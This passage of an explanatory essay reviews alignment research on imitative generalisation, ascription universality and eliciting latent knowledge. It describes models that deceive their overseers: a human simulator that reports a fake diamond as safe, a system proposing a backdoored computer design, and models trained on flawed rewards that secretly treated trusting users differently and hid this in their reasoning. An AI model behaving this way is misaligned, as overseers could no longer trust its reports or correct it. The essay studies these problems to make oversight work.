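The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. A single statement that is certainly false makes it zero. If Z makes 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely and independent of each other, the probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they are always either all true or all false, the probability is 99%. The prior therefore depends heavily on how the statements are connected, but a person can only think about a few statements at once.

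It would help if each statement depended on only a few others, but Irving shows why this is unlikely when a generative model produces the statements. Such models usually have an internal space in which a small step changes the output slightly. A series of small steps might lead from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves to one about huskies being related to wolves and, much later, to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence is closely related to the next, but the first and last are unrelated. There is therefore no natural line between related and unrelated statements, and any one statement is closely related to a very large number of others.

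*Notes on Learning the Prior* mentions that Bowman and colleagues produced chains of sentences much like this with a real language model. In one chain, "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it". If Z contained both, the probability that all its statements were true would be zero. Attaching a probability to each statement might solve this but would make the prior even harder to estimate.

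Irving then considers the weaker hope that the probability of the whole can be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of statements. An example adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows how this can fail. When a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are both true only if the roll is 1, which has a probability of 1/4. All three are true in the same case. If the last statement is replaced with "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still both true with a probability of 1/4, but the three can never all be true. Someone who checked every pair would see no difference between the two sets.

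A dishonest debater could exploit this by citing pairs to support a Z that is impossible as a whole. Shah responds that developers must either block arguments that rely on small groups where such arguments are known to mislead, or make sure that a short counterargument always exists. Nobody has worked out how to do either in general. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said he didn't see how a model could communicate statistical knowledge to people without a simplifying assumption of this kind. He thought safety would then depend on whether a margin could cover the resulting errors, or on some other way of restricting a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

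A more basic objection is that people are bad at judging in advance how likely things are. Much of science exists because plausible ideas turn out to be false. A defender of the scheme can reply that science mostly works by collecting more data, which affects the fit and not the prior. The defender can add that if an overseer with amplified help came to think a network's preferences among rules were better than her own, she could adopt them. This is a fair reply, but it relies on her being able to tell whether the network's preferences are better.

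### Whether the helpers have to generalise instead

Another difficulty is that the assistants explaining Z to the overseer are models too. If they learned to help her on dam summaries and she then uses them on tunnel summaries, they have to generalise from D to D*, which the scheme was meant to avoid. A commenter made this point to Christiano about a year after the original post.

Christiano answered that the developer should train separate assistants for D and D*, or train one set on both at the same time, rather than train a model on D and then run it on D*. For the tunnels, this means restarting the amplification loop from questions about tunnel reports that the overseer can answer without help.

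The same worry applies to the model that unpacks Z. A tunnel summary might need a passage that no dam summary needed, so the model might never have been trained to produce it. Christiano argued that there would be a reason to check every passage when estimating Prior(Z), because a passage that never helped with D would make Z needlessly complicated. The passages wouldn't have to be opened explicitly, as long as each came up somewhere in the huge tree of questions. This argument assumes that the estimate of the prior is thorough, and Irving's work suggests that thoroughness is the hardest thing to achieve.

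The commenter then asked why the developer needs Z at all, since assistants starting from scratch on D* could consult the dam archive itself. Christiano replied that the assistants would still have to work out how to use a million labelled summaries at least as well as ordinary training does. If Z is much smaller than the archive, finding it once saves them from repeating that work on every question.

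These answers seem right about the training procedure, but they rely more heavily on the original assumption. The overseer must be able to give good answers about tunnels at every stage, starting with the unaided ones. If she can't recognise a bad answer to a simple question about tunnels, the assistants will learn her mistakes, however good Z is.

In the same exchange, Christiano was less optimistic than he had been in 2020. He had pictured Z as far larger than a network, but now expected it to be about the same size as the network's weights, since those are a compressed record of what the network learns from D. He thought that if Z had to contain all of that information, it would probably have to look a lot like the weights too, and he said that finding a version people could reason with seemed "really hard". He wondered whether the scheme might only restate the original problem.

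Irving also thought Z would probably end up as something like the weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then become a form of Microscope AI, and that researchers could reasonably work on interpreting networks directly. It also quotes Barnes saying on a podcast that she and her colleagues didn't have a version in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right.

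### Searching for readable instructions

No published experiment appears to have tested the full scheme. The closest recent work is on prompt optimisation, which improves a language model by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. This resembles searching for a text Z that fits D, but it usually has no equivalent of Prior(Z), and a language model applies the text instead of a person.

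Several of these experiments use *GEPA* (2025). One model attempts a set of training tasks using initial instructions, and a scoring rule grades the results. A second model is given the tasks, attempts and scores, and rewrites the instructions to improve the scores. The method repeats these steps and keeps the instructions that score highest.

GEPA's results are some evidence that searching through readable text can be competitive. According to the summary in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), GEPA beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by up to 20 percentage points across six tasks and needed as few as a thirty-fifth of the attempts. These best-case figures come from tasks with a scoring rule, so they don't show how well the search would work if each new Z also needed a person's opinion.

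*Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports a less favourable result. GEPA started from defective instructions for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Another search method, which tested explicit guesses about what was going wrong and sometimes restarted at random, reached 87.57% from the same starting point, so GEPA had failed to find good instructions that existed. Christiano's search would face the same risk with far longer texts.

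The amount of computation needed for searching might fall. In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate that an ordinary prompt search takes 100 to 1,000 calls to a language model for every new task. They train a model to read some examples and write the instructions in one go, and a second, fixed model then uses these instructions to label 20 further examples. This is a bit like Barnes's suggestion of training a model to imitate how people come up with hypotheses about dog breeds, but Xiao and colleagues' model learns to write instructions that work, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

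In the experiment most relevant to safety, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026) compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks they built with flawed scoring rules. In one task, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs, and the rule rewarded agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past and correcting users who were more sceptical. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned to treat the two groups differently but almost never mentioned this in their written reasoning. GEPA, by contrast, produced instructions that spelled out the whole procedure, including how to identify trusting users.

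A language model then removed the objectionable parts of the instructions. As Biddulph and colleagues had hoped, the score under the flawed rule fell, while performance on the intended goal improved. This comes closer to Prior(Z) than anything in the other experiments, because the model rejects parts of the text that a sensible person wouldn't accept. But it did so after the search had finished, so the rejections couldn't guide the search towards better texts. They also concerned whether instructions were acceptable, whereas Prior(Z) concerns whether claims are likely to be true.

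In two of the three tasks, none of the readable instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. The rest may be due to a weak search, or to strategies that are hard to put into words. A reader of the post noticed the similarity to imitative generalisation and said they didn't know of any experiments on it.

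*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives another reason to think that text has limits. It reports a search for prompts that would reproduce the effect of directly changing a model's internal activity. For a small Llama model that normally refused to write a hacking program, neither GEPA's instructions nor prefixes made of adjustable numbers reproduced the answer that the direct change produced. The tests were preliminary and used a model trained to refuse such requests, so they are weak evidence about whether text can convey knowledge.

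### What a readable text leaves unclear

A person can read instructions without knowing how they will affect a model's behavior. In the experiment with trusting users, Biddulph and colleagues found that some edited instructions still contained advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance". When the model followed this advice, it tended to endorse users' false beliefs, although the text contained no instruction to do so. The instructions also omitted bad habits that the model had before the search began.

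*GEPA* includes a more extreme example, in which the search ran in reverse. It looked for additions, such as trivia, that would make a model do worse without contradicting the task or removing information the model needed. The resulting text cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. A reader could easily have thought the text was distracting but harmless.

Christiano's scheme has some protection against this because the model f predicts what a person would conclude from Z. A person told to use the word "quantum" wouldn't start believing in conspiracies, and trivia wouldn't make her much worse at mathematics. The protection would disappear if the developer had a language model interpret Z in her place to save money, unless its interpretations had been checked against hers.

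Another risk is that Z stores the answers to D instead of lessons from D. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA wrote instructions for an agent that carries out computer tasks, and the instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the added text was notes on individual tasks, with exact file locations, error messages, and phrases that the automatic checker looked for in the output. Most of it would be useless on a different set of tasks, although all of it was readable.

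Christiano's score should discourage this, because a person who hadn't seen the data would give any particular file location a very low prior, and the detail would have to explain enough of D to make up for that low prior. GEPA has no such penalty, so this result is better evidence of what happens without the prior than of how well the prior would work.

Cognitive scientists have run a more limited test of the prior itself. They fitted priors over simple symbolic rules to people's behaviour in concept-learning experiments, with some success. This suggests that a model can learn which short rules people find natural, but it gives little evidence about whether the same holds for a text long enough to replace a million dam summaries.

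The scheme depends on the assumption that people who read a text learned from D would give good answers on D*. None of the prompt experiments tested this, because language models applied the text in all of them. A check from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) could be adapted to test it. The paper froze the instructions that GEPA had written and ran them again after balancing or reversing the link between ranks and labels, much like moving the huskies from snow to grass. A developer could give the frozen instructions to people, have them label the altered cases, and compare their answers with those of a network trained on the original data. For the tunnel reports, someone would also have to read a few hundred carefully enough to know which answers were right.

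## Comparing what the human process knows with what the model knows

A person can give sensible answers about tunnel reports and still know less than the model she is checking. If the dam overseer and her assistants miss the table in the annex, even a perfect prediction of their rating will be too high. So predicting the amplified overseer's answer is enough for oversight only if that answer uses whatever the model knows.

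Giving a person the same material as the model may not be enough, because she may be unable to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a person. She receives every measurement that the drone's AI does, but she can't interpret the scanner's output, so the AI may have much better guesses about the shape and distance of nearby objects.

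In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define precisely when a question-answering system, A, is better informed than another computation, C. For oversight, A is the amplified overseer and C is the model she supervises, or the process that trained it. He called the property he wanted "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to signal that the definition was preliminary.

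### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano finds out what A believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, then it believes this is probably true. This method would fail for a system that answered dishonestly or didn't understand the language. But the overseer can only use what A tells her, so it makes sense to give A no credit for knowledge it doesn't report.

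C may not answer questions at all, so Christiano uses ascription procedures, which are rules for working out what a computation believes from how it works or behaves. He gives several examples:

- Put questions to C in some code, then either accept its answers or infer what it would have to believe to give them.
- Treat C as pursuing a goal. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves show how much it thinks a pawn is worth.
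- Work out which facts C's behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, but would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, then the program "knows" that it is prime. (Christiano isn't sure this can be made precise, since 113,327 couldn't have failed to be prime.)
- Look at C under one condition, or at one part of C. A system that answers differently in Spanish and English could have two sets of beliefs.

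These procedures can disagree. The chess program's moves reveal beliefs about chess if it is trying to win, but beliefs about people if it is trying to look human. Christiano requires A to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to C, rather than trying to decide which procedure is right. He doubts that there is one correct account of what even a human "really" believes. His requirement makes A's task harder, but it is a sensible precaution, because A then has to take into account a model's plan to deceive the overseer even if only one reasonable procedure reveals it.

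A commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that one could ascribe those beliefs to it, or beliefs about which operations please God. The choice makes no difference, because A can easily do better than arbitrary beliefs. C is hard to match only when its computation makes its beliefs accurate.

A procedure is unreasonable if it does the hard computation itself. For example, someone could run a weather model and then choose a way of "reading" a clock's hands as an accurate flood forecast. The accuracy would come from the weather model, not the clock. Christiano has no general rule for excluding such cases, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

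Another commenter saw a more basic problem. They said they had shown that nobody can, in general, deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations, and that beliefs seemed to have the same problem. Considering every reasonable procedure partly answers this, because nobody then has to find the one correct interpretation. But someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and they may not be able to tell from behaviour alone.

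### What it means for A to dominate C

No real system could be better informed than C if that required all its estimates to be closer to the truth than C's. Suppose A has all of C's beliefs and also learns, correctly, that a storm is coming. For each of a dam's floodgates, A raises its estimate of the chance that the gate will jam. For the gates that don't jam, A's estimates are now further from the truth than C's, even though A knows more.

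Christiano therefore judges A and C from the point of view of an observer with expectations of her own. Write E for the observer's expectations, Eᴬ for A's and Eᶜ for those ascribed to C. From her point of view, A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

E[X | Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)] = E[Eᴬ[X] | Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)].

Φ stands for information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "A's estimate of X is about 70% and C's is about 90%". "Nice" roughly means that the information is simple to state and leaves a margin, so "about 70%" is allowed but "exactly 70%" isn't. The margin helps avoid paradoxes when X is itself a fact about A's answers. In words, whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of A and C, her estimate of X equals the estimate she expects A to give.

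Suppose X is 1 if a particular floodgate jams this winter and 0 if it doesn't. A gives a 70% chance of a jam, and C's ascribed belief is 90%. The condition holds here if the observer knows both numbers and still says 70%. She might know that C relies on a vibration sensor, and that A has the same readings plus evidence that the sensor reads too high in cold weather. A dominates C only if she would defer to A in this way on every quantity, whatever she learned about their beliefs.

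Suppose that A gives each of 400 gates a 70% chance of jamming, while C has detected a pattern in recordings of the gates' motors that A can't find. C's ascribed belief is 90% for 300 of the gates and 10% for the other 100. If C's numbers are accurate, 270 of the 300 and 10 of the 100 will jam. That is 280 out of 400, or exactly 70%, so a check of A's average accuracy would show no error. But an observer who knows C's track record and sees 70% from A and 90% from C will say 90%. The left side of the equation is then 0.9 and the right side is 0.7, so A doesn't dominate C.

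If C recommended leaving a gate alone, the amplified overseer would estimate the risk at 70% whether C's evidence implied 10% or 90%. Training C on her ratings would give it no incentive to act on the pattern it had found.

Dominance also depends on how each system reaches its estimates. Two computations could give identical numbers, one by working through the problem and the other by returning a lucky guess that a programmer typed in. The observer might reasonably trust only the first.

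### From dominance to universality

No fixed A can dominate every computation, since some other computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, and writes the result as A[C]. For a given observer and language, this family of systems is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how large the gap could be, he said he was hoping for something like HCH with a budget of kn dominating HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Without such a limit, supervising a model could take vastly more computation than running it.

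In the idealised version of the proposal, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, but in the practical version A can also use C itself as a hint. For example, an overseer's assistants might be able to see the model's weights and internal activity throughout training.

Ascribing beliefs to a computation is different from ascribing a judgement to a person. "The overseer would put this summary at 20% after three days of reading" is a prediction of what she would say under specified conditions, and anyone could test it by giving her the report and three days to read it. "The model believes that the summary is unfaithful" is an interpretation of the model's current state. No single test can settle it, because different ascription procedures may give different answers.

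When A is HCH, the person who can consult copies of themselves, asking A what it believes gives whatever the person would say with the copies' help. The comparison is therefore between the judgement ascribed to the person and the beliefs ascribed to the model. If HCH dominates the model, an observer who could see both would accept the person's judgement, so that judgement is a good target for a predictor. Otherwise, the judgement leaves out something the model knows, and predicting it more accurately won't supply what is missing.

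Christiano thinks the safety of amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal, but he doesn't claim that it is. He expects arbitrary, complicated inputs would make people behave badly, so he would restrict them to inputs they can handle sensibly. One of his idealised versions also gives HCH advice. HCH rates how useful each possible piece of advice would be for a question. A perfect search, which nobody could carry out, then finds the highest-rated advice of about the same length as C's description, and HCH uses it to answer. Christiano also lists versions that developers could build, but he thinks none of them is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, even if HCH itself is.

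### The four-year-old and the adult

The intuitive case for universality comes from *implementing our considered judgment*. Suppose a four-year-old is asked about political economy and can consult copies of himself. His considered answer probably won't be better than his first reaction, because none of the copies knows how to make progress. But an adult can ask "How should I approach this question?", then ask what the suggested method overlooks, then spend a few days applying the replies.

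Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults, unlike the child, are past a threshold beyond which more time and more copies could make up for a lack of intelligence. Computers have a similar threshold. A machine with a few basic operations can run any program given enough time and memory, while a pocket calculator can't, however long it runs. For people, the threshold would also depend on working conditions. Christiano expects that an adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too, since she couldn't process the replies.

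The comparison with a child can also be used against Christiano. Someone much smarter than us might conclude that the process was fine but we weren't smart enough to carry it out. Christiano accepts that if there is no threshold, the child's wrong answers strongly suggest that adults will get wrong answers too. He adds that our considered judgement would probably still be much wiser than we are. That may be enough for someone who wants good advice, but it doesn't much help an overseer whose model knows more than she would even after careful reflection.

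Adults seem to be past the threshold in chess, where a person who knows the rules and follows the right procedure gets perfect answers. But everything in chess follows from the rules, whereas a model trained on millions of examples may know things that can't be deduced from anything the person has been told.

### Knowledge that comes without an explanation

Christiano looks closely at one kind of C because it resembles machine learning. This kind of C searches for a program, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then uses f to answer new ones. How easily HCH could match this C depends on how f works.

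If f makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", HCH can follow the deductions, see that the rules explain the past answers, and conclude by Bayes' rule that the rules are probably true. It can then apply them to new questions itself.

A simulation is a harder case. If f simulates every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob, it arguably knows a great deal about them, but only as the positions of atoms. HCH would have to find a way to translate those positions into facts about people. Christiano hopes this wouldn't be much harder than finding f. A physical model that C selected because it explains facts about people must already contain part of the translation.

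His strangest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and column stands for a proposition, though nothing in the program identifies which one. Each entry can be read as the probability that two propositions are both true, and the entries must satisfy some logical constraints. For example, if "interest rates fall" and "profits rise" together imply "investors buy shares", then the probability that rates fall and profits rise can't exceed the probability that rates fall and investors buy shares. Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one that maximizes a certain formula, and one corner of that table is its forecast.

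HCH can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but the rest of the table may contain accurate beliefs about many other things. A mathematician might be able to explain why the formula works. But Christiano points out that the explanation could be far longer than the program and far harder to find, and he doesn't expect every good method to have one. HCH would therefore have to use the program's success to learn how to read the table. Christiano hopes the correct reading would stand out because it explains both why the table obeys the constraints and why the forecasts are good. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative".

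He is more optimistic about a program f that designs another program, g. If A dominates f, then A knows whatever reasons f has for expecting g to work, and can use them to understand g. He worries much more about opaque programs that "just work". The pattern in the floodgate motors could easily be opaque in this way. A network might use it only because it predicts jams, and people might have no shorter way to describe it than listing the network's weights. The same difficulty arose with the background text Z.

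### Whose expectations count

Dominance depends on the observer, who may know things that A doesn't. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that an AI they built serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs might disagree.

A commenter gave an extreme case, in which X is a random number that the observer has just thought of. A can't know it, so the equation fails, however much A knows about everything else. The commenter suggested a weaker requirement. Once the observer knows A's estimate of X, further information about A and C shouldn't change her own estimate:

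E[X | Eᴬ[X]] = E[X | Eᴬ[X], Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)].

Christiano replied with a counterexample, illustrated here with invented numbers. A and C both know that 20 tonnes of water a second will flow through gate 0 and 80 through gate 1. The observer doesn't know either figure, but she has secretly picked gate 1, and X is the flow through the gate she picked. A doesn't know her choice, so it estimates X as 50. After hearing only that estimate, she still doesn't know the flow through gate 1. When she hears A's separate estimates for the two gates, she changes her estimate of X to 80. A therefore fails the weaker test too, although C knows nothing that A doesn't.

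The choice of observer becomes harder when developers, for safety, limit what each person in HCH can see. People then lose any knowledge they can use only when they see a lot at once, so HCH is no longer universal to an observer who still has that knowledge. Developers would have to settle for a less informed observer, and a commenter asked why anyone should trust that observer's verdict. Christiano answered that if you would expect an AI to behave well without knowing much chemistry, you should be fairly happy, even though it might cause a chemical disaster that you would have foreseen if you had known more. He also blamed the difficulty on a deficient definition. His answer isn't very reassuring for the dam overseer, who probably lacks expertise in the subject of the reports.

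Even if A dominates C from the point of view of a well-informed observer, C might still trick A. For example, C might propose a computer design with a backdoor that lets an attacker take control. Christiano says that if the backdoor will work, A[C] will know about it. But C could succeed by luck if it relied on an assumption that A considered silly and the assumption turned out to be true. Dominance means only that the observer has no reason to expect this. Luck becomes a bigger worry if someone tries thousands of computations and keeps one that fools A. Christiano would then treat the whole selection process as C, so that A has to dominate that as well.

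### Beliefs that only the training process had

Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) raises a different problem, drawing partly on points by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. If a model is secretly planning to deceive its developers, a suitable ascription procedure could detect the plan in the model's internal reasoning. An enormous table that lists the model's output for every input would give equally deceptive outputs, but a procedure that examines only the table would find no plan because the table does no reasoning.

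Hubinger doesn't expect real AI systems to be giant tables. But he thinks distillation could produce something similar, because the fast model might learn to reproduce a slower system's outputs without repeating its reasoning.

Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that the relevant test is whether A dominates the training process that produced it. This test removes the counterexample but makes universality harder to achieve. Hubinger notes that developers who could read everything inside a finished model might still need to make its training equally transparent.

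Hubinger's post also describes another version of universality, which compares a system's stated beliefs with all the other beliefs one could ascribe to that same system. This makes it a test of honesty. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, and mentioned that Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI called a similar property "belief closure".

### A later formal treatment

Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a single causal model, which records what affects what and with what probability. This lets them avoid choosing between procedures for ascribing beliefs. They note that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief. Some define beliefs by what is represented inside a mind, and others by how the agent tends to behave.

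They justify using a causal model with earlier work by two of them, Richens and Everitt. The two proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps making the best possible decisions however its environment changes must have learned how that environment works. Their result resembles Christiano's idea of inferring beliefs from the successful pursuit of a goal, but with conditions precise enough for a proof. But those conditions are restrictive. For instance, the agent's decision can't affect anything in the environment except its own reward.

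In this framework, an honest answer is the one the agent considers most likely, given what it has observed. A system that gives a floodgate a 70% chance of jamming and one that gives it 90% would both honestly answer "it will jam". The honest answers of A and C would therefore differ only on the 100 gates to which C gives a 10% chance of jamming.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the real environment, and that the developers and the agent share a language for them. This removes the problem of translating a description of atoms into one of people, or of reading an unlabelled table, which they leave to future work. They acknowledge that it's unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

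Friedl and colleagues' main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favour any particular agent among those that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that reports the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. They don't discuss universality, but it would make this result much less worrying, because if the evaluator dominated the agent, her best guess would already reflect what the agent knew.

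## When a model gives the answer a human would believe instead of the true one

Suppose a model has processed the dam report's annex, and the overseer asks it whether a summary is faithful. She hopes it will answer from everything it has processed. A model that does this is a truthful reporter, and its answers are right as long as its information is right. But training a model on questions that people have answered might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say and outputs that.

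A careful developer would train only on summaries that the overseer can judge confidently. In the invented cases below, only the first three summaries could go into the training set.

| Summary | Overseer's answer | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the report throughout | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| Gets the dam's height wrong, though it is on page one | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
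| Leaves out a warning in bold in the conclusions | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Conflicts only with a table in the annex | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Gives the right flood figure, which the conclusions misprint and the annex corrects | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |

Both models get full marks on the first three, and thousands of similar summaries wouldn't separate them.

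Christiano gives a formula for what an idealised person would answer in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

In the formula, q is the question, ω is what the person observes, and s is a way the world might be, as she pictures it. O(s) is what she would observe if s were true. She works out how probable each s is given her observations, and Answer turns those probabilities into words. The formula's only inputs are q and ω. So if two reports differ only in an annex she doesn't open, a perfect simulator of her must give the same answer about both, even if the model has read both annexes.

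### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety.

In their example, a network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to the predicted video that people would rate highest. Some highly rated plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a convincing fake in front of the camera. To predict the video in those cases, the predictor must have used the information that the fake would be there. Information that the predictor uses but doesn't output is called "latent knowledge".

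To extract this information, the developer adds a reporter, a part of the network that can use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" She trains it on scenes that people can follow, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has one variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The truthful reporter, which they call the "direct translator", finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the person's terms. The human simulator feeds only the actions and the predicted video into the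 person's Bayes net and reports what she would conclude, so if the video is a good enough fake, it reports that the diamond is in the vault.

A planner that used this simulator would do no better than one that asked people to watch the video, because it would still pick plans that fool them.

### Why training may favour the simulator

So far the two reporters have matched the training labels equally well, but several things could give the simulator an advantage. Mistakes in the labels are the most obvious. When the overseer calls a bad summary faithful and her answer goes into the training set, only the simulator matches that label.

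Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes an evaluator makes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every agent that earns the most reward possible however its environment changes simulates the evaluator. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and always overlooks one kind of bug. An agent that also passes code with that bug earns more reward than one that reports it. Real networks never reach this optimum in training, so the theorem describes what training favors but doesn't show that any particular model will become a simulator.

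Even labels without mistakes can teach a model to predict people. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers that differ in wording, and the model has to produce the one the person would write. Doing that well probably takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks.

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano argues that the simulator may also be much easier to specify than the truthful reporter. Both need a detailed model of the world, and since people are part of the world, a good enough world model can already predict what they will write. The simulator only has to locate the world model's prediction of what goes into the training set. The truthful reporter also needs rules for translating the world model into language, and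 specifying the meanings of words takes a lot of information.

His illustrative figures are a trillion bits for the world model, plus either 1,000 for the simulator or 10,000 for the truthful reporter. If training favours short descriptions, each extra bit halves a model's starting probability, so the simulator starts out favoured over the truthful reporter by 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

Enough data can overcome the 9,000-bit lead. If each reporter gives 99% probability to the answer it prefers, a correctly labelled question that would fool people favours the truthful reporter by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, so about 1,400 such questions would cancel the lead. But every label that contains a human mistake favours the other reporter by the same amount, and someone has to find the right answers to 1,400 questions that fool people. The calculation also treats training as a search for the shortest description,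 which is only a rough picture of how networks learn.

### Better-informed labellers

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, so the counterexamples show that a remedy could fail but give little evidence of how often it would.

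The builder might start by getting labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the video herself. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong, so a simulator of the observer gets this scene wrong and is penalized.

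The breaker replies with a better simulator, which works out what a person would conclude if she checked all 100. This simulator gets the scene right, but it will still miss an attack that relies on something no person knows, such as an obscure way of corrupting a computer's memory through its transistors.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors, through amplification or a similar scheme. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and competent. They object that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, may find useful knowledge with far less compute than any process that has to produce explanations. A future network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If so, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train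 a predictor that knows more than her assistants can teach, and a model that simulates the best-taught person her budget allows will fit all the labels.

Imitative generalisation, which searches directly for knowledge that people can use, has a different problem. The description of the world that predicts best might have no variable for "diamond", and then people could use it to label only the video.

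### Making the simulator more expensive

The developer could instead keep the labels and add a penalty that the simulator finds harder to avoid. Christiano and colleagues go through several.

**Complexity.** The simulator has to contain a model of the person, while the truthful reporter only has to define her concepts in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might then favour the truthful reporter. But a model of the person has a fixed size, and the translation gets longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger. At some point the translation costs more. (Christiano's earlier argument, that the world model already contains people, would make the simulator cheaper still.)

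Penalizing computation could favor the truthful reporter, because it can reuse work the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. This fails if a person's reasoning about the training scenes is easy to imitate. The simulator then needs no more computation as the predictor grows, while translating from a predictor with, say, 10¹³ variables keeps getting slower. Christiano and colleagues think this remedy is more promising than the previous ones, because a training set full of hard puzzles might give the truthful reporter a real advantage.

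The simulator needs the finished video, but the truthful reporter only needs to know what happens to the diamond, which the predictor may work out earlier. The developer could therefore penalise reporters that rely on the last steps of the prediction. The breaker responds with a case in which a robber rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undetermined. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will say "safe" early enough to avoid the penalty.

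The developer could check whether answers are consistent across similar scenes. If tampering is obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, a simulator reports it only in the first, and a person who saw both answers might get suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whatever set of answers passes the checks that people can apply. The computation this requires would depend mostly on the checks, not on the size of the predictor, so with a large enough predictor it could take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and consistency checking seems to me the remedy that most deserves more work.

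A related idea is that the developer could reward variety in a reporter's answers, since the simulator gives the same answer to identical videos and the truthful reporter's answers may vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this goes wrong. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video. If the video leaves a 10% chance of theft, the reporter will report theft a tenth of the time whether or not one happened, so its answers vary without carrying any extra information.

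None of these remedies survived the game. Christiano still put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Getting the truthful answer to pay for itself

In an earlier post, Christiano had tried to cancel the simulator's 9,000-bit advantage with a more elaborate scheme. It uses a single network with two output parts, or heads, that share a world model of N bits. One head gives truthful answers and the other predicts human answers.

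The developer imagines filling in the network in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads, at 1,000 + 10,000 bits, and half of the world model. The second stage fills in the rest, including how people behave, on condition that the two heads agree on a set of carefully labelled questions. Most ways of filling in the people would break that condition, because the imaginary people would use words wrongly. If only one way in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ satisfies it, the condition does 10,000 bits' worth of the work of specifying the people. The total is

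(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

which is what the simulator costs alone. The translation rules have paid for themselves by helping to describe the people who use the language.

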